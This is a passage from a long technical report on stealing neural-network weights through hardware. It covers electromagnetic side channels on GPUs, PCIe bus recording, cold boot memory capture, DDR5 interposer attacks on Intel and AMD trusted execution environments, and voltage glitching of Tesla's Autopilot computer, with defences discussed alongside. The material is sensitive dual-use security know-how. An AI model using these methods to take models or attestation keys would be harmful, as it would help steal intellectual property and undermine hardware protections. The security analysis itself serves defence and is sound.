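Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the eight-layer classifier exactly, but 5,000 traces were enough to make a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 84.45 per cent. That is enough if the attacker sees how many bits change. An attacker who sees only how many bits are set would need 20,000 traces.

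Rounding explains both results because it hides the difference between neighbouring weights from the attacker and removes most of the resulting errors before they reach the rest of the network. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, the running total matched the correct one again within a few additions more than 80 per cent of the time. ReLU removes other errors by turning negative totals into zero, so a wrong total of −2 gives the same output as the correct total of −3. Convolutions spread errors because they combine many inputs, but enough errors disappear for the copy to work.

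Some errors are large but easy to repair. At 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the copy's accuracy fell sharply because the attack had reversed the sign of every weight in one of the last layer's kernels. The copy then consistently misidentified one of its ten classes. All the inputs to that layer are zero or positive, so reversing the signs hardly affects how many bits change. An attacker can notice the misidentified class with a few labelled photographs and flip the signs back.

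The approximate copies were also good enough for designing adversarial attacks. Altered images made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original model about as often as images made with an exact replica. A thief therefore seldom has a reason to recover the weights exactly, except perhaps to isolate the small changes made by fine-tuning.

Partial recovery can be useful too. The thief can tell where the attack starts to fail, because the best guess no longer stands out clearly from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest. For all three image classifiers, the more layers the team had recovered, the fewer labelled images it needed to bring the copy within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

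### The effect of realistic noise

A small amount of simulated noise raised the number of traces needed to attack the eight-layer classifier from 5,000 to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised the number to 400,000, and when the noise was doubled again, 800,000 traces were not enough.

Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level by simulating the first GPU attack and adjusting the noise until the simulated results matched the attack's. The noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits. The signal, which is the number of set bits in a random 16-bit value, has a standard deviation of only 2, so the noise was roughly 400 times as large. They then repeated the simulation under conditions a real thief would face. The table gives the share of weights recovered exactly from 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0.

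| Simulated conditions | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with the correct earlier values supplied | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Trained weights, using the attacker's own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.7% |

The upper row follows the method of the original experiment, which used the true earlier weights to attack each new one. Because the simulation matches that experiment, it also suggests that the physical attack missed some weights. In the lower row, errors build up, and the attack has failed by the second layer.

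This is strong evidence that Horvath and colleagues underestimated the effort needed to copy a full model, but it doesn't settle the question for every GPU. The noise estimate is indirect and comes from one experiment, and combining several signals, as the *Kraken* team did, would reduce the effect of noise. The simulation also tested only 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Adding 8-bit integers in a 32-bit register causes no rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues say integer models may be easier to attack. Floating-point rounding also depends on the hardware. On the RTX 4090, Llama's 16-bit weights feed into 32-bit totals, which keep 24 significant bits instead of 11, so rounding should hide much less. The loss of variety in deep layers would remain in all these cases.

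### Combining measurement with queries

Another approach uses the physical signal to answer a yes-or-no question, then finds the weights by algebra instead of measuring them. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues developed this method in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which a cryptography journal published in 2026.

The attack applies to networks that use ReLU, where a neuron is active only when its total is positive. The attacker finds one input that makes the neuron active and another that leaves it inactive, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the change. After about 40 tests, the input lies almost exactly where the total is zero. Each such point gives an equation for the weights.

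Take a neuron with two inputs, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a constant *b*. If the search finds the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), then

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 0 and 2*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ + *b* = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *w*₁ = −2*w*₂, and substituting this back gives *b* = *w*₂. The values *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are therefore in the proportion 2 : −1 : −1. The next layer's weights can compensate for the unknown overall scale but not for a wrong sign, so the attacker finds the sign by checking which choice gives consistent equations in the next layer.

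Researchers had previously recovered weights with queries alone, by looking for places where the model's output changes direction. That is difficult when the model returns only a label, because the attacker can't tell which neuron caused the change. Coqueret and colleagues showed that max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several numbers, can defeat one such method by hiding the change entirely. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites a newer query attack, also from 2026, on convolutional networks with max pooling. A physical measurement makes the task simpler because it shows the state of a chosen neuron directly.

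The team's largest target had 1.7 million weights, and the copy matched the original's answer on 93.2 per cent of test images. The copy of a shortened MobileNetV1, with 5,234 weights, matched on 88.4 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and which the attacker must train on the model's answers. When the team gave the MobileNet copy the true last layer, agreement rose to 99.56 per cent.

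These results assume that every measurement is correct. On a real microcontroller, one electromagnetic trace identified a neuron's state correctly 85.9 per cent of the time. The chance of getting 40 tests in a row right is then

0.859⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

so almost every equation would be wrong. Repeating each measurement 13 times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to 99.9 per cent, and about 96 per cent of the equations would be correct. The attacker would still have to identify the bad ones, and the team left this for later work.

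The attack also requires many measurements. The first layer of the largest target has 512 neurons with 3,072 inputs each. At 40 tests per equation, that layer takes about 63 million of the 67 million runs in the simulated attack. Repeating every run 13 times would bring the total to about 870 million, which would take 100 days at 100 runs a second.

On a GPU, an attacker would have to pick out one neuron's state while many others change, which Coqueret and colleagues have not attempted. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. The team has not tested networks with 8-bit weights. Many current language models, including Llama, use activation functions that, unlike ReLU, change smoothly around zero, so there is no sharp boundary to search for. The hybrid method is therefore more promising for image networks on small devices than for language models in a data centre.

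### Protecting weights on a GPU

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and advised users to prevent physical access. A company can do that in its own data centre but not for a camera or robot it sells. In principle, masking and shuffling work on GPUs as they do on smaller chips.

Horvath and colleagues also suggest a low-overhead change for 16-bit models. A neuron usually adds a constant, its bias, after summing all the products. If the GPU started the running total at the bias instead of at zero, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². The change does not suit the 8-bit software they studied, which stores the bias in a different number format from the running total. To defend against the hybrid attack, the owner would have to protect the activation function, for example by shuffling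 the order of the neurons.

Bigger GPUs are somewhat harder to attack because an attacker may need several probes to cover all the multiprocessors, and an H100 has 132 of them. The owner could also mask only the first layer. All these attacks work through the network in order, and an attacker who cannot recover the first layer does not know the inputs to the second. Masking one layer would add much less computation than masking them all, but none of these studies tested this approach. It would do little for a fine-tuned public model if the owner had changed only the later layers, because the attacker could download the first layer.

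## Tapping the connections between chips: Hermes and TEE.fail

The electromagnetic attacks on GPUs infer each weight from the faint signals the GPU's arithmetic gives off. The weights also travel to the GPU from the computer's main memory, and an attacker can record them directly if that link is unencrypted. Encryption prevents this, but the type Intel and AMD use for server memory has a weakness. Researchers have exploited it to steal the keys that certify a machine as protected.

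### Recording a model on its way to the GPU

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt complete models from traffic on PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU. They considered a company that licenses a private model to customers and delivers it inside a machine. The company can encrypt the disk and protect the model in the main processor with a TEE, but the customer can still open the case and insert a protocol analyser, an instrument engineers use to debug PCIe hardware.

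The processor sends data commands and launch commands to the GPU. A data command copies something into the GPU's memory, such as weights, an image or the code of a GPU program. A launch command starts one of those programs and gives the addresses of its inputs and outputs. These commands are mixed with a lot of other traffic. When a small network classified one image, the team recorded about 1.08 million data packets on one GPU, of which only about 20,000 were useful.

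NVIDIA does not publish the format of the commands, so the team first worked it out on GPUs it controlled. It repeatedly copied known data to a GPU and searched the recordings for the same bytes, which showed how a data command begins. It worked out the format of the launch commands by launching programs with known arguments. The team also ran known networks under NVIDIA's profiling software, which lists each GPU program by name as it runs. Different types of layer use different programs, so the team could build a database that matched each program's code to a type of layer.

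To decode an unknown model, the team first sorted the packets, because replies to the GPU's requests can arrive out of order. They then used each launch command to find a program's code, and looked up the code in the database to get the type of layer. When one program wrote its output to an address that another read from, the two layers were connected, so the team could work out the architecture from the addresses. On each GPU, a layer's settings were at fixed positions in the launch command. For example, the number of filters in a convolution came 101 words after the start of the command's data on the GeForce GT 730 and 95 words after it on the RTX 2080 Ti.

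The launch command also pointed to the layer's weights, which the team traced back to the data command that had loaded them. The GPU often copied weights to a second address before using them and later reused the first address for other data, so the team had to track what each address held at each moment. For very large blocks of weights, the command did not give the size, and the team calculated it from the layer's settings. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has

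3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights,

which fill 294,912 bytes at 32 bits each.

The team tested three public image classifiers on the GT 730, the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 Ti.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
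| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, but this did not affect their answers because dropout is used only during training. The attack needed only one recorded run, whereas the first electromagnetic attack on a GPU needed up to 20 million traces to recover fewer than 10,000 parameters.

The main limit was the analyser's memory, which held 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. A version of VGG16 trained on larger photographs has about 500 megabytes of weights, but loading and running it produced slightly more traffic than the analyser could store, because PCIe and the GPU add other data. If traffic grew in proportion to the weights, 70 gigabytes of weights would produce about 560 gigabytes of traffic, far more than the 64-gigabyte analyser that Zhu and colleagues suggest as an upgrade could hold. They also propose,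 but did not test, recording a different part of the model on each run and joining the parts. A patient attacker could probably do this, because the weights are the same each time the machine loads them.

Zhu and colleagues named encryption as the first possible defence, but ordinary GPUs had no encryption circuits at the time. NVIDIA has since added them for its confidential mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, that mode encrypts the path for launch commands as well as bulk data copies, so an analyser can read neither. Each launch therefore takes slightly longer, and software must encrypt or decrypt bulk copies in pieces of about half a megabyte.

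GPUs running large models also send data to each other over a link called NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes this link as unprotected on the H100, a Hopper chip, so GPUs must exchange secure data through the main processor. *CloakLM* says that confidential mode encrypts NVLink on both Hopper and Blackwell. The two papers disagree about Hopper but agree that NVLink is encrypted on Blackwell, which the benchmark study confirms.

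A model on a GPU without confidential mode is exposed even if nobody attaches an analyser. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can then leak the data sent between the processor and the GPU.

### Freezing a small computer's memory

An attacker can also take the model once it is in memory. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used a can of compressed air to take models from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi was controlling Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Intel's software can encrypt the model's files on the memory card, but the Pi must decrypt them in its own memory before sending the model to the stick.

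This was a cold boot attack, which relies on chilled memory keeping its contents through a restart. The team sprayed the Pi's memory chip until it reached −30 °C, replaced the memory card with its own and restarted the computer. A Pi clears its processor cache when it starts but not its main memory, so a program on the new card could save whatever the memory still held. Afterwards, the attacker can put the old card back and the device works as before. Won and colleagues estimate the cost at under $10. (They describe the memory as static RAM, but the Pi's main memory is dynamic RAM, the type used in memory modules.)

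The team recovered 99.96 per cent of the data at −30 °C, 99 per cent at −20 °C and 62 per cent at −10 °C. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote hardly helped, because the errors often recurred in the same bits.

The team could correct the architecture because Intel's software stores it as a text file in which each layer has an opening and a closing tag, and the tags and settings come from a limited vocabulary. A syntax checker and a dictionary could therefore find and repair the damaged characters. This worked in all 100 attempts on each model.

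The weights are harder to correct because almost any number could be a valid weight. The team calculated how many weights there should be from the architecture, then searched the memory for an unbroken run of that many numbers that did not look like text. It accepted the run if at least 90 per cent of the values lay between −5 and 5. Most wrong bits change a weight only slightly, but one in the exponent can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would overwhelm every other number in the layer. The program halved such a value until it fell below 5, which turns this one into 4. The result is still wrong, but the network can tolerate a few errors of this size.

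After these repairs, 0.04 per cent of the weights were still wrong. The copies of six small image classifiers lost at most 0.5 per cent of the originals' accuracy. The team then simulated a much worse recovery, in which 1 per cent of the 1s and 0.1 per cent of the 0s had flipped, and the loss rose to as much as 70 per cent. To repair this, the team trained the copy to imitate the original device's answers on 10,000 public photographs, without the original training data. The better of two training methods reduced the loss to between 3 and 8 per cent.

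Intel advised running the model in a secure enclave, a TEE that protects part of a program, but cheap host computers often don't have one. Clearing the memory at start-up would block the attack as the team performed it, although Won and colleagues warn that an attacker who opens the chip might disable this step.

### Why encrypted memory can still leak

A server with a TEE encrypts the protected program's memory, so chilling or tapping the memory modules yields only ciphertext. But Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data stored at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext, for as long as the key stays the same. In simplified form, the AES-XTS method computes

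ciphertext = *E*(data ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is the AES cipher and *T* is a number that depends on the address. The same data looks different at two addresses, which hides some patterns. But *T* does not change between one write and the next at the same address.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either YES or NO at one address. The table shows what someone watching the memory would see, with each ciphertext shortened to two characters. Fresh encryption is an alternative that mixes in a new number on every write.

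| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Fresh encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NO | 7C | 7C |
| 2 | YES | 3A | 3A |
| 3 | NO | 7C | B5 |
| 4 | NO | 7C | 1F |
| 5 | YES | 3A | E8 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can see that writes 1, 3 and 4 store the same value without knowing the key. If the observer can also make the program store NO once, they learn that 7C means NO, so 3A must mean YES. They can then use these pairs to decode everything the program later stores at that address. With fresh encryption, the ciphertexts do not repeat, so the pairs cannot be used to decode later writes.

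The method works when a program stores one of a few known values, as some programs do when they sign a message. It does not help the observer read ordinary weights from main memory. AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, and a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a dictionary.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC used this weakness to steal the keys that sign attestations. *TEE.fail* describes the first tap on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its socket and carries a copy of the signals to a logic analyser. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, and they assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around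 $170,000.

Old logic analysers are cheap but too slow for modern memory, so the team slowed the memory down. According to Safeheron, a digital-asset security company, they changed a speed setting stored on the memory module, which slowed the whole system. Safeheron gives a single figure of 1,333 million transfers per second for the team's work on both DDR5 memory and its predecessor, DDR4.

The interposer could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules, with 16 channels in total, before a DDR5 server will turn on its TEEs. The team worked out how the processor divides addresses among the modules, then modified the operating system to place the data it wanted on the tapped channel. It also emptied the processor's caches, since data in a cache never crosses the memory bus, and paused the protected program at chosen moments to match its steps with the recording.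 The attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as the hardware. A server's operator normally has both, and a TEE is supposed to protect data even when an attacker controls the operating system.

The target was an Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which runs inside the TEE and holds a signing key unique to the machine. To make a signature, it chooses a secret random number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. For speed, it splits *k* into pieces of a few bits and looks up each piece in a precomputed table, which has 16 entries if the pieces are 4 bits long. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts of the table's entries, watched which entry the program used at each step, and so learned *k* piece by piece.

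Knowing *k* reveals the signing key *d*, because a signature in this scheme consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and a number

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where *z* is a digest of the message and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Rearranging gives

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*.

The attacker can see *s*, *r* and *z*, so *k* was the only unknown. One signature was enough to recover the key.

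The team did this on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the stolen key, the team could sign false reports for both of Intel's TEEs: SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Any computer, even one with no protection, could then present those reports.

On AMD's latest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a ciphertext hiding feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data by tapping the wires. The extracted keys were a program's own, not the key that signs AMD's attestations.

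Researchers have since obtained AMD's equivalent secret from an earlier generation of chips without touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on the EPYC Milan that uses a flaw in firmware decryption to take control of the chip's security processor. A second flaw, in the circuit that controls access to the chip's fuses, then exposes the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

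### From a false report to a stolen model

TEE.fail lets an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, so a model's owner may send the model to it. The attack did not read weights out of a GPU's memory.

A model's owner normally checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU before releasing the model's decryption key. The researchers forged the processor's report with the stolen Intel key. For the GPU, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. If the owner accepts both reports, the decryption key goes to an ordinary machine, whose operator can save the decrypted model as a file.

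NVIDIA's signing key remained secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each H100, where only one security processor on the chip can reach it. But NVIDIA's confidential mode also relies on the TEE in the main processor, because it holds the code and data before they go to the GPU. If the main processor's report is false, the owner has no reason to believe that the model will go to the GPU described in the other report.

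Chuang and colleagues tested this on two applications built with dstack, software for running programs in Intel's TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The demonstration did not involve a company's private model, but Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models among the uses of TEEs.

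Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough on its own. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain whose computers share one master key inside their TEEs, without needing Intel's signing key. It tapped the memory of one computer, extracted that computer's private key from the protected program, and used it to obtain the master key. A protected program that receives a model could be vulnerable in the same way if it uses its private key in operations that leak through the memory bus.

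### WireTap, Battering RAM and an earlier tap

TEE.fail came shortly after two attacks on servers with DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and likewise used a passive tap and a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack whose interposer alters the signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The attacker can then use one address to reach data that a protected program stored at the other. The processor checks for such duplicates when it starts, but the interposer behaves normally during the check and redirects addresses only afterwards. According to Intel, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. SecurityWeek reported that they had published everything needed to build the device, and that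 no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

The $170,000 estimate came from an even earlier attack. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted, and ignored the encrypted data. The order in which a program reads its memory can reveal what it is doing.

The costs in the table come from Chuang and colleagues, KU Leuven and Keysight, a maker of test equipment.

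| Attack | Memory | Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2020) | DRAM | Records addresses | About $170,000 | Patterns of memory access |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys; a program's keys on AMD |

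Unlike the attacks on the Infineon TPM and the RP2350, none of these attacks requires opening a chip. The attacker can also remove the interposer afterwards and put the server back into service.

### Whether a TEE should resist physical attack

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel had stated in 2021 that AES-XTS gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position and names the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the platforms involved. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its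 TEE.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many people use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some networks admit any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Security researcher Bruce Schneier makes the same objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

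The vendors published the limitation in advance, but not all specialists have understood it the same way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, says the threat models for Intel's and AMD's TEEs include an attacker with physical access to the host machine and its memory. It also says NVIDIA's confidential mode defends against someone who taps or alters the PCIe traffic. A server can therefore have a GPU link that resists a physical tap and main memory that does not, and the GPU's security depends on both.

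How much this matters to a model's owner depends on where the machine is. In a large cloud provider's data centre, guards, cameras and locked racks make it hard to install an interposer, and the provider itself would lose a great deal if it were caught installing one. When a customer runs a licensed model on its own server, as in the case Zhu and colleagues described, the customer has physical access and is also the most likely thief, so the vendors' exclusion removes the protection the owner most needs.

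### Proposed repairs

Fresh encryption would remove the cause of WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers worked this way, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version was designed for a terabyte. The difficulty is that the processor has to remember the number it mixed into each write. Suppose it keeps an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data. A terabyte of memory then needs

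10¹² ÷ 64 × 8 bytes = 125 gigabytes

of counters. The processor also has to fetch a counter for many of its reads and check that nobody has restored an old one. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel dropped the personal-computer version partly because of its effect on performance, and does not expect a robust hardware repair soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

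An integrity check is easier to provide. The processor stores a short code with each block of data and flags any block that does not match its code. Intel offers this on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect addresses. It should do little against TEE.fail, because a passive tap does not alter the data and the ciphertexts still repeat.

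Other proposals leave the memory bus vulnerable and try to establish who can reach it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation vouches for the machines it runs. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that users keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and send secrets only to those. Intel's attestation can support such a list, because the owner of a platform can show which certificates belong to its machines.

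A list of approved processors would defeat an attacker who steals a genuine key from a server at home, because that server is not on the list. It would not help if someone tapped a listed server before the data centre bought it, or if an employee tapped it later. These measures also require trusting the operator, which TEEs were meant to make unnecessary. They suit an owner who rents machines from a cloud provider, but not one whose customer insists on running the model in its own building.

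### Memory inside the GPU's package

All these interposers rely on the socket of a replaceable memory module, and the high-bandwidth memory inside a GPU's package has no such socket. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says that opening the package to probe that memory is outside the scope of NVIDIA's confidential mode, and that the dense wiring and protective layers create a high risk of permanent damage.

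The package does not rule out every attack on the memory. Won and colleagues read the Pi's memory through the computer's own start-up process, without removing the chip, and suggest this approach for memory stacked inside a package. On an accelerator, an attacker would need a way to run their own software after a reset but before the firmware clears the memory, and nobody has demonstrated that on a data-centre GPU.

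Encrypting this memory would guard against both approaches, but the evidence that current accelerators do so is weak. Hopper does not encrypt its HBM, and published accounts of Blackwell conflict. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA promises a single protected domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 of its own Vera processors and the links between them. This removes dependence on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, but NVIDIA's description does not specify how the system protects its memory.

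AMD's advisory on TEE.fail concerns its server processors and does not cover the HBM in its Instinct accelerators. Model owners should assume that an Instinct accelerator holds their weights in memory as plaintext unless AMD's documentation for that product says otherwise.

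## Disturbing the power supply at start-up: the Tesla Autopilot computer

Most of the attacks on server memory observe a machine that is working correctly. In fault injection, or glitching, the attacker instead briefly disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause a useful error. Start-up is a good time to do this because that is when a device checks which software is authorized to run. In December 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin showed how they had used an error at start-up to take control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

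### A chain of signatures

A device with secure start-up runs only software that its manufacturer has signed. Code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the first program it loads from flash memory. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how this chain begins on a newer Autopilot computer, HW4. The flash chip holds Tesla's root certificate, which contains the public key for checking signatures. The main chip permanently stores a hash of that certificate, a short digest that changes if the certificate does. At start-up, the built-in code hashes the certificate and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, the code uses the certificate to check two further certificates and then the first program.

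Someone who holds the board can rewrite the flash chip, replacing the root certificate and signing everything after it with their own keys. All the later signatures are then valid and only the hash comparison fails, so the attacker needs to cause an error only in that step.

### How a voltage drop skips a check

A processor works in steps set by its clock. During each step, signals pass through a series of gates, and at the next tick the registers store whatever has arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the supply drops for a moment, some signals arrive late and a register stores an old or half-finished value.

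That value may be an instruction or the result of a comparison. Suppose the program has an instruction to stop if the hashes differ, followed by one to load the next program. If the processor misses the first instruction, it loads the next program as though the hashes had matched. The attacker can't choose which error occurs, but can restart the chip and try again. In the team's tests on HW4, a drop that was too short had no effect, and one that was too long reset the system.

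### What the Berlin team needed

At the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob presented their attack on HW3, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2019. They bought the circuit board from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, a translated German news report, says their equipment cost €600.

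Those sums do not include labour. Keysight's *Hacking Tesla with Fault Injection* (2024) reports that the team took several months to get the shape of the voltage drop right, and had to alter the board repeatedly without making it unstable. They also had to time the drop, and used the board's status messages and its traffic with the flash chip to narrow the search to 25 microseconds, which is still 40,000 clock cycles at 1.6 gigahertz. The security processor that checks the signatures has its own supply line, so the team could disturb it without the heavy electronics that the chip's larger processors would have required.

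Keysight calls this the most basic form of fault injection and says modern commercial equipment would make it easy to repeat. Keysight sells such equipment, but the team's later results also suggest that the attack is easy once the set-up works. On the one HW4 chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, which at 33 attempts a second is about one success every six seconds.

Devising the attack would score roughly 11 or 12 points on ENISA's scale: 5 or 6 for the months of work, 5 for an expert and 1 for standard equipment. If every car of a type runs the same model, only this score counts, and it is well below the 16 points needed for a rating.

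### What they recovered

According to the abstract of the talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), the attack gave the team root access (full control of the operating system) and let them extract arbitrary code and user data, as well as several cryptographic keys. One of those keys is unique to the computer and identifies it to Tesla's servers. The user data included GPS positions and a video that the car's previous driver had deleted. The team also confirmed the existence of "Elon mode", a hidden setting that lets the car drive without the driver regularly touching the wheel.

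The abstract does not mention model files. Keysight says the team extracted some of Tesla's proprietary material but encryption protected other data. The German press claimed that competitors could use the results to replicate a significant part of Autopilot, which goes further than the abstract.

The researchers told Tesla about the flaw before the talk. Tesla did not answer questions from the magazine Der Spiegel, and Halfacree's *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* also reported no public response. Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new protection against glitching in HW4, a computer Tesla introduced in 2023, but Tesla had probably finished its design before hearing from the team.

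The attack poses little danger to drivers. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* explains that an intruder would have to remove the computer and put it back with the glitching equipment attached. VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching*, which covers the same team's earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system, points out that a glitch has to be repeated at every restart. That does not hinder someone who wants to copy a model, because one successful start is enough.

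### From control of the computer to the weights

On many devices, an attacker with root access could copy the model. The software that loads the weights has to find the file and, if it is encrypted, obtain the key, so whoever controls that software can do the same. The number of weights hardly matters, and the copy is exact, since the noise and rounding that limit electromagnetic attacks on GPUs don't affect it.

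Tesla designed the Autopilot computer so that root access to its main processor is not enough to read the neural-network weights in plaintext. The computer downloads the weights in encrypted form, and Tesla's servers send the key separately, encrypted for that computer. A small safety processor decrypts the key. The chip then decrypts the weights inside memory reserved for its neural-network accelerator, and they never leave it unencrypted.

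The weights are vulnerable because their encryption key is briefly in plaintext in the safety processor's own memory. The glitch targets the security processor, which checks the software that the chip's other processors run. An attacker who defeats the security processor may therefore be able to run their own code on the safety processor and read the key. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key as extractable and warn that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular, but they do not report decrypting any. Someone with both the key and the encrypted file could recover the whole model by ordinary decryption.

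The team also lists two other keys as extractable: the one that identifies the computer to Tesla and, with a question mark, the one that encrypts its storage. The chip's root keys appear to be safe. The team recommends handling keys wherever possible in key slots, which are stores inside the encryption circuit that let software use a key without reading it.

### Inferring weights one bit at a time

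Faults can also reveal weights directly, but much more slowly. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) adapted a method of attacking ciphers for use on image classifiers with 8-bit weights, of the kind that run on small microcontrollers.

The attacker uses a laser to force one bit of a weight to 1 as the chip reads it from flash memory, then checks whether the model's scores for an input change. If they do, the bit must have been 0. If they don't, the bit may already have been 1 (a "safe" error), or it may have been 0 and the change in the weight was too small to affect the rounded scores.

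Take a weight of 125, which is 01111101 in binary. The first bit counts as −128.

| Value of the bit forced to 1 | Weight becomes | Scores | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −3 | Change | The bit was 0 |
| 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 | 125 | Stay the same | Nothing certain |
| 2 | 127 | Change | The bit was 0 |
| 1 | 125 | Stay the same | Nothing certain |

A change of 2 was enough to alter the scores, so changes of 4 to 64 should have altered them too. The attacker therefore concludes that those five bits were already 1, which leaves only the last bit unknown. This reasoning can be wrong, but in simulations on a convolutional network it raised the share of recovered bits from 47 to 80 per cent, and soon fewer than 1 per cent of the added bits were wrong.

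The choice of input affects how many bits an attacker can recover. When the model is certain of its answer, a small change to a weight rarely shows in the output. Images that left the convolutional network uncertain revealed 33 times as many bits on average. Hector and colleagues generated such inputs with a program that needed only the model's scores, and used about 1,500 of them to recover 90 per cent of the weights' most significant bits.

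With the unknown bits filled in at random, the copy classified only 26 per cent of test images correctly. The team then trained it on 8 per cent of the original training data, keeping each partly recovered weight within the range its known bits allowed. If the first two bits are 0, for example, the weight must lie between 0 and 63. Accuracy rose to 75.27 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent for the original, and the two models' predictions matched on 85.58 per cent of images.

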